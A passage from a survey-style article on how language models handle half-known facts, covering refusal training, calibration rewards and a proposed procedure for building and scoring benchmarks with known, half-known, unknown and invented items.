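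The method needs two candidate answers and a question with several clues. A question about when two countries signed a treaty has almost nothing to delete except its subject. Tong and colleagues therefore recommend measuring uncertainty to detect unstable answers and using outside evidence to detect facts that the model has learned wrongly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly separates errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur under every wording.

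### Training around the uncertain middle

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use internal signals to choose better examples for refusal training. Ordinary refusal training labels a question as known or unknown by whether the model answers it correctly, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted answer counts as ignorance. They first ask the model 10,000 trivia questions and train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong by its internal activity. The probe draws a flat boundary between the two groups. For each new question, they calculate the distance

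$$d(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where *x* is the model's internal activity and *w* and *b* define the boundary. They discard the three-quarters of questions nearest to it, and train the model to answer the rest on the known side and say "I don't know" to those on the unknown side.

The probe was unreliable near the boundary, a region An and colleagues call the gray zone. For the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, its AUROC was below 0.6. The choice of training questions also affected the trained model. An and colleagues use a score out of 100 that rewards answering questions the original model got right and declining those it got wrong. Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on TriviaQA after training on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary and 73.2 after training on the nearest quarter. With R-Tuning, the older method, it scored 75.0. Training only on questions that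 the model got entirely right or entirely wrong in ten attempts, a simpler filter, gave a score of 76.2, nearly half of the improvement over R-Tuning.

The method makes the ends of the scale clearer by leaving out the middle, which probably contains many half-known facts. The trained model may still handle those facts better, but An and colleagues don't report results for them separately. If an associated error looks like recall internally, the probe may place the question well inside the known side, where the model is trained to answer. The model would then learn the correct answer to that question, but not how to recognise similar mistakes.

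The trained Qwen3-8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented things but only 67.6% of questions with false premises about real things. An and colleagues attribute the gap to an "illusion of knowledge" that familiar subjects create. That fits the name-recognition mechanism, but the two sets of questions also require different skills. Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way, declined 98.2% of questions about invented things and slightly more, 99.2%, of another set of unanswerable questions about real-world topics.

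Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, keep the uncertain questions and adjust the reward. The model attempts each question several times. A right answer earns about 1 point and a wrong one loses at least 1, with a further loss that grows with the model's confidence:

$$\text{reward for a wrong answer} = -1 - 0.5\,c^2$$

where *c* is the average probability of the words in the answer. A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore earns −1.41, and one at 30% earns −1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on the other attempts. It is positive if the model is probably right less than half the time when it answers, and negative otherwise.

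For the treaty, which the model got right 9 times and wrong 11 times, the formula gives about 0.17 points for abstaining. Answering with 45% confidence each time would earn −0.22 on average, so training would push the model towards declining here and towards answering when it usually recalls the fact. Across two models and three sets of questions, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%. But the models could consult documents, so some of their errors came from misreading a text rather than half-remembering a fact.

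This approach misses consistent errors because the model learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same question. If it answered 1872 every time with the same confidence, every attempt would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from that question.

Nearly all the evidence on internal signals comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, usually completing a sentence or giving a short answer. Cheang and colleagues didn't test long answers, models that reason before answering, or models' own statements of confidence. Reasoning might change the results considerably, since Calderon and colleagues found that it recovers many facts that models have stored but can't recall directly. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity of the leading commercial models, so they have to judge from the answers what those models half-know.

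## How to build a test set that covers half-known facts

A test can show how a model handles half-known facts only if its builder has identified those facts. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method, dividing 1,200 short questions into four zones, from well-known facts to questions with no answer, and fixing the zones before testing any model.

### Four zones fixed in advance

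| Zone | Questions | Contents | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | Public questions on better-known subjects, such as where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor | Answer |
| B | 300 | Public questions on less well-known subjects | Answer |
| C | 240 | Public questions made harder, for example by suggesting a plausible wrong answer | Answer |
| D | 240 | Questions with invented names, unsupported links or missing details | "I don't know" |

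The main score is the share of questions on which a model responds as the zone requires. Meng and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 24 billion parameters on 1,080 of the questions and kept the rest for development. Qwen3.5-9B scored highest, at 57%. It answered 48% of the real questions correctly and declined 92% of the questions in zone D. Qwen3-8B declined every question in zone D, but also 36% of the real questions.

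Of the 867 real questions, Qwen3.5-9B answered 419 correctly and 399 wrongly, and declined 49. Its hallucination rate on real questions, meaning the share of wrong answers among those it didn't answer correctly, was therefore 89%, while it answered only 8% of the questions in zone D. For Mistral Small 3.2, the figures were 94% and 6%. Some of this gap comes from the test's design, because some of the real questions were multiple-choice, which encourages guessing, and the main score gives zero both for a wrong answer and for declining a real question. Even so, a developer who looked only at zone D would think these models rarely guess.

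We can't tell how many of the 399 wrong answers concerned half-known facts. The researchers asked each question once per prompt, with randomness turned off, and the zones describe the questions rather than any model's knowledge. The zones don't rank the questions by difficulty either, since Mistral did better in zone C than in zone B (47% against 29%), while Qwen3-8B did worse (18% against 31%).

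The benchmark also records the risk of contamination, which happens when a model sees a test question and its answer during training. Meng and colleagues labelled each real question as low, medium or high risk, based on its phrasing, how well known its subject is and how standard its answer is. They then compared high-risk and low-risk questions from the same zone, subject area and question type, but only ten questions in each group had a match. Mistral was 10 points less accurate on the high-risk questions in this comparison, but 42 points more accurate on them when the researchers matched questions by zone alone. The labels are useful as a record, but they can't be used to measure how much contamination affected the scores.

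The researchers also checked whether wording alone could identify zone D questions. They trained a simple classifier on the 120 development questions, using only patterns of letters and words. On the test questions, it separated zone D from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" pointed to zone D, and a model could have used the same cues.

### Finding half-known facts with fewer queries

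Repeated sampling would show what each model knows, but it takes a lot of compute. Aijaz and colleagues used their Arabic Wikipedia data to look for ways to reduce it. When a single sampled answer was wrong, their eight-answer test also classified the fact as unknown 91–97% of the time, but separating known facts from weakly known ones took at least four answers. Asking about every fact once, and asking again only where the first answer suggested some knowledge, reduced the compute needed for labelling by a factor of two to three for models that reason first and by a factor of up to 5.6 for Gemma 4 12B.

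This shortcut works better for finding unknown facts than half-known ones. If a model gets a fact right 30% of the time, a single answer has a 70% chance of being wrong. The high precision also depends on the data, since most of the facts were unknown to every model tested.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search directly for items that a model passes about half the time. Their program starts with a simple request and adds complications, such as extra constraints or a persuasive objection from the user. They try each item 40 times, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for an item with a 50% pass rate. They applied the method to refusals, instruction-following and resistance to pressure from users. The method would be hard to apply to facts, because complicating a question about a treaty's date makes the question harder without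 making the date less familiar to the model.

An automated search can also find questions that are uncertain for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Wang and Lu trained a program to write questions by rewarding changes in how widely the model's word probabilities spread. About 20% of the questions fell in the middle range. The program placed "Are there limits to human creativity?" beyond the model's knowledge, but people could answer that question in many ways however much they knew. Each candidate question for a test of half-known facts therefore needs a single documented answer.

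Statistical methods can reduce the number of questions too. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses other models' past results to choose questions, and matches the precision of random selection with up to five times fewer queries. But this method estimates a model's overall accuracy, whereas a test with knowledge bands needs a label for every fact.

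### A procedure

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, calls identifying questions beyond a particular model's ability "an open problem for benchmark design". The paper suggests grouping questions by subject or observed difficulty for now. Repeated sampling is a more direct way to identify these questions. In the table, "published" marks steps that researchers have used or proposed for a similar purpose, and "synthesis" marks steps that combine or extend their methods. The full sequence is also a synthesis and has yet to be tested.

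| Step | What the builder does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw facts | Takes facts from natural documents at every level of popularity | Published: Aijaz and colleagues, and WikiProfile by Calderon and colleagues |
| 2. Attach a ladder | Lists accepted answers from precise to rough | Published: GRANOLA QA. Using the ladder for sorting is synthesis |
| 3. Sample | Asks each question many times and requires an answer | Published: Gekhman and colleagues |
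| 4. Sort | Groups facts by how often answers are right and how often they agree | Correctness is published. Adding agreement and rough answers is synthesis |
| 5. Match | Gives known, half-known, unknown and invented items the same templates and style | Synthesis, with a wording check from Meng and colleagues |
| 6. Fix the rule | Publishes the scoring rule before seeing any scores | Stated penalties are published. Applying them to these bands is synthesis |
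| 7. Score | Collects new answers and lets the model decline | Synthesis, based on ordinary statistical practice |
| 8. Report | Gives each band's size, error rate and margin of error | Ravikumar proposes similar reporting. These bands are synthesis |

### Drawing and sorting 3,000 facts

Suppose a builder draws 3,000 facts, 300 from each of ten levels of Wikipedia page views, with no more than one fact per page. Mixing popular and obscure subjects makes it more likely that every band will have enough facts. If another model writes the questions, the builder should exclude it from the test, as Aijaz and colleagues did.

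The answer key needs care because a missing alternative name can make a known fact look unknown. In a pilot of 200 facts, Aijaz and colleagues counted 6 as known in English. When they added other accepted names to the key, the count rose to 30.

The builder then asks each question 20 times, which gives 60,000 answers. The model has to answer every time, since a refusal could mean either caution or ignorance. It should also run in the same mode as in the final test. Turning on reasoning raised the share of Arabic facts that Gemma 4 12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0%. The table gives possible rules for sorting the questions, with invented counts.

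| Band | Result in 20 answers | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known | At least 18 exactly right | 900 |
| Half-known, unstable | 3 to 17 exactly right | 480 |
| Half-known, rough | At most 2 exactly right, but at least 15 right at a coarser level that a guess would rarely reach | 150 |
| Half-known, misplaced | At most 2 exactly right, not rough, and at least 10 giving the same wrong answer, which documents link to the subject | 70 |
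| Unknown | None right, even roughly, and no such repeated answer | 1,100 |
| Set aside | Everything else, including faulty questions | 300 |

The treaty of 1871 goes in the unstable group because nine of the model's 20 answers were right. If the model had answered 1872 all 20 times, the treaty would count as roughly known, because 1872 is in the right decade. Obama's birthplace counts as misplaced if the model always answers Chicago.

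Some repeated answers are only default guesses, such as "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. To check for this, the builder can ask the same question about an invented person with a similar name and set the fact aside if the model gives the same answer.

A repeated "wrong" answer could also be right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, and found that high model confidence was strongly associated with faulty questions or answer keys. Correcting these faults raised models' accuracy on the affected questions by 30–40 points. A person should therefore check every fact in the misplaced group against its source.

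The builder now picks 400 facts at random from each of the three main bands and adds 400 invented items, for a total of 1,600. The three half-known groups contain 700 facts in total, which is enough. If only 5% of the candidates had been half-known, the 3,000 candidates would have yielded 150 half-known facts, and the builder would have needed about 8,000 candidates to reach 400.

### Why new answers have to score the items

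The 20 answers used for sorting shouldn't also count towards the final score, because some facts reach their band by luck. Suppose the model gets each of 1,000 facts right 80% of the time. By chance, it will get about 206 of them right at least 18 times out of 20, and the builder will label those facts as known. The model's error rate on them will be about 8% in the sorting answers but about 20% when it answers again, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

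The same thing happens with facts that the model rarely gets right. If it gets a fact right one time in ten, it has a 12% chance of getting it wrong on all of 20 attempts. The measured error rate is then 100%, although the real rate is 90%. With eight attempts, that chance rises to 43%.

Published tests show this drift. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) screened out questions that leading models could answer, but those models scored above zero on the finished test. The paper attributes this to randomness in the models' answers. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a similar effect in choosing the best model. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the model that came first on a random half of the tasks scored, on average, about 2 points lower on the other half.

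The builder therefore uses the old answers only for sorting and collects one new answer to each of the 1,600 items, letting the model decline. The new answers don't correct the labels, so some facts will still be in the wrong band. Sorting a sample of facts a second time shows how many labels stay the same. In the retest by Aijaz and colleagues, only about 60% of the "weak" labels did.

If the model gives definite wrong answers to 30% of the 400 half-known items, the standard error is

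$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{400}}\approx0.023$$

or about 2.3 percentage points. The table gives invented results for all four bands.

| Band | Definite wrong answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 4% | 1.0 points |
| Half-known | 30% | 2.3 points |
| Unknown | 12% | 1.6 points |
| Invented | 5% | 1.1 points |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the rate for half-known facts is probably between 25% and 35%. The 18-point gap between half-known and unknown facts has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If only 100 of the half-known facts were roughly known, a 30% error rate for them would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

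Asking 2,000 different questions would be more informative than asking each of the 400 questions five times. Repeating questions would reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the result would still depend on which 400 facts the builder picked.

### Matching the wording

Comparing bands is fair only if their questions look alike. To make an invented item, the builder can take a real question, such as one about when two countries signed a treaty, and replace the treaty's name with a made-up one in the same style. The bands also need the same mix of languages. Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 51.5% of its unknown facts when Aijaz and colleagues asked in Arabic but only 5.0% when they asked in English, so the model would look more cautious on a band with more Arabic questions.

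The classifier from *Know2Guess* makes a good final check. The builder can train it on part of the finished set and test how well it separates each pair of bands in the rest. The AUROC should be close to 0.5 for every pair. If it is much higher, the builder should rewrite the questions that reveal their band.

Matching can't remove every difference. Gekhman and colleagues avoided using fake facts to teach a model new information because they worried that fake facts might behave differently from real ones. Half-known subjects also tend to be more popular than unknown ones, since popularity affects what a model learns. The builder can compare the two bands within each level of popularity, though some levels may have too few facts in one band.

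### Separate bands for each model or one shared set

A shared set takes less work and makes models easier to compare. Fitting the bands to each model means testing each one on different facts, so one model's set may be easier than another's.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its benchmark gives every model the same set of about 3,500 questions but uses each model's own failures to decide which ones are beyond its ability. Models are scored out of 100 on recognising flawed questions and, separately, on recognising their own limits. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for flawed questions and 29 for its own limits, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74 and 67. A test with only flawed questions would have made the two models look almost equal. But the benchmark doesn't separate half-known facts from unknown ones, so the lower scores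 could come from either.

Another approach gives models different questions and places the results on one scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this with methods from school testing. Wang and colleagues use a simple version, in which the chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between the model's ability *θ* and the item's difficulty *β*:

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

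This assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model. Factual recall fits that assumption poorly, because two models of similar ability can know quite different facts.

The best compromise is probably to use the same 3,000 candidates for every model but sort them separately for each one, and to report the size of each band. Suppose model A half-knows 700 of the facts and answers 30% of those wrongly, while model B half-knows 300 and answers 50% wrongly. B has the higher error rate on half-known facts, but it would make about 150 such errors across the whole pool, compared with about 210 for A. Someone choosing a model needs both the error rate and the number of errors. Testing only the facts that every model half-knows would avoid this complication but leave few facts to test. If three models each half-knew 700 of the 3,000 and overlapped only by chance, they would have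 about 38 in common.

### Whether sorting by agreement is circular

If a builder labels facts as half-known because the model's answers vary, low agreement between answers will look like a good warning sign of half-knowledge, but only because the labels were defined that way. Testing on new answers doesn't solve this, because if the model's answers to a question vary in one run, they will usually vary in the next.

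Sorting by correctness alone would avoid this, but it would not separate scattered wrong answers from repeated ones. A builder can keep both kinds of information by using agreement only to pick out the misplaced group and measuring confidence another way, such as by the percentage the model gives.

Sorting by correctness also affects confidence tests. Nearly all answers in the known band are right and nearly all in the unknown band are wrong, so a signal that tracks only how familiar the subject is could have a high AUROC across the whole test. The AUROC within the unstable band is more informative because the model gives both right and wrong answers there.

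Agreement is still the right standard for faithful uncertainty, because that measure compares a model's wording with the variation in its own answers.

Wang and colleagues checked their method for circularity by recalculating each item's difficulty without results from the model for which they had found the item. The items found for stronger models were still harder, with rank correlations of 0.82–0.97 in the four categories.

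### Keeping the bands current

Bands go out of date as models learn, and developers might train on any public item. Meng and colleagues recommend a public set for development and a hidden test set that its owners refresh from recent sources and release after a delay. Invented items need replacing too, because a model can learn that a published name is fake.

Replacing every question would make it hard to tell whether models had improved or the test had become easier. School exams avoid this problem by repeating some questions from one version to the next, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains how these shared questions, called anchors, link different sets of questions. The builder could keep a quarter of the items hidden as anchors and sort them again for each model. The old model should also answer them again. Otherwise, part of the new model's apparent progress could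 be regression to the mean, which affects any facts chosen for their extreme results.

Test builders can sometimes save work by reusing one model's labels for another. In the Gemma 4 family, 98% of the facts unknown to the 31-billion-parameter model were also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter one. Someone testing both could sort the facts for the larger model first, then assume that those unknown to it are also unknown to the smaller one.

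Filters based on an older model are less dependable. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal multiple-choice questions until one model could do no better than chance without seeing the question itself. Two of 11 other models still did better than their preference for certain answer positions could explain.

### What mix reflects real use

Equal bands make it easy to compare error rates, but users don't ask equal numbers of known, half-known, unknown and invented questions. An estimate for real use has to weight each band's error rate *e* by its share *w* of users' questions:

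$$\text{overall error rate}=\sum_b w_b e_b$$

With the hypothetical results above, weighting the four kinds of question equally gives an overall rate of about 13%. The rate would be about 10% if 70% of users' questions concerned known facts, 20% half-known facts, 8% unknown facts and 2% invented things. It would be about 16% for a historian whose questions were 40% known, 40% half-known, 15% unknown and 5% invented.

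A single weighted figure is convenient for a leaderboard, but it depends on each category's share of users' questions, which outsiders rarely know. Page views are a rough substitute, though people may ask a chatbot about things they couldn't easily find on Wikipedia. Companies could estimate the shares better by sampling their users' questions and sorting them in the same way. Until they do, test builders should publish the separate rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

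### How to score a hedge

A model can protect its score by hedging everything if hedged wrong answers aren't penalised, but hedging brings no benefit if they are penalised as heavily as flat wrong answers. *Composition Collapse* (2026) grades answers about real facts strictly, marking "insufficient evidence" as wrong, along with a year given without its month when the question asks for both. That makes sense for a test of exact recall, but it penalises honest answers about half-known dates. Ravikumar leaves partial answers as an open problem.

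Graders can put off choosing a scoring rule if they record the most precise level of detail each response gets right, if any, and whether the model answers flatly, hedges or declines. They can then apply different rules to the same records. Comparing half-known facts with known ones shows whether the hedges are informative. Hedging on 80% of half-known facts gives users a useful warning if the model hedges on only 10% of known facts, but not if it hedges on 80% of those too.

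The builder still has to choose the main scoring rule in advance, because small changes to it can reorder the models. Ravikumar rescored old SimpleQA results with different penalties for wrong answers. OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first of eight models when the penalty was 1 point and fifth when it was 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had declined 75% of the questions, rose from fourth to first. This is another reason to publish scores at several penalties.

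### Whether to allow web search

A test of what a model remembers has to turn search off, as Meng and colleagues do. With search on, the model could look up the treaty's date or even find the published answer key, so the builder couldn't tell whether the date was half-known.

Many people use chatbots that can search, and for them an error that search would prevent matters less. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on their Arabic questions would rise from 8.5% to about 87% if it looked up the facts it didn't seem to know. This estimate is an upper limit because it assumes every search finds the right passage.

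Half-knowledge could still cause errors when search is available, because a model may not look up a familiar subject. The builder can test this by sorting facts into bands with search off, then scoring the same items both without search and with optional search. Recording how often the model searches in each band would show whether it looks up half-known facts as often as unknown ones.

### A checklist for existing tests

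| What to check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Half-known facts | Repeated answers from the tested model identify them | The builder assumes that obscure facts are half-known |
| Answer key | One documented answer per question, with alternative names | Nobody checks the key when a model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer |
| Wording | A simple classifier can't tell the bands apart | Invented items have their own style or vocabulary |
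| Sorting and scoring | Each uses separate answers | The same answers do both |
| Refusals | The model must answer during sorting and may decline during scoring | A refusal during sorting counts as ignorance |
| Scoring rule | The builder fixes it in advance and reports several penalties | Declining a half-known fact scores no better than getting it wrong |
| Rough and hedged answers | Graders record precision and firmness separately | Every response is simply right or wrong |
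| Confidence | The measure differs from the one that sorted the facts | Agreement both defines the bands and predicts the errors |
| Results | Each band has its own size, error rate and margin of error | One average covers everything |
| Web search | Search is off for sorting, and any results with search are separate | The report doesn't state whether models could search |
| Updates | Hidden items, dated versions and new labels for each model | Labels from an old model apply to new ones |
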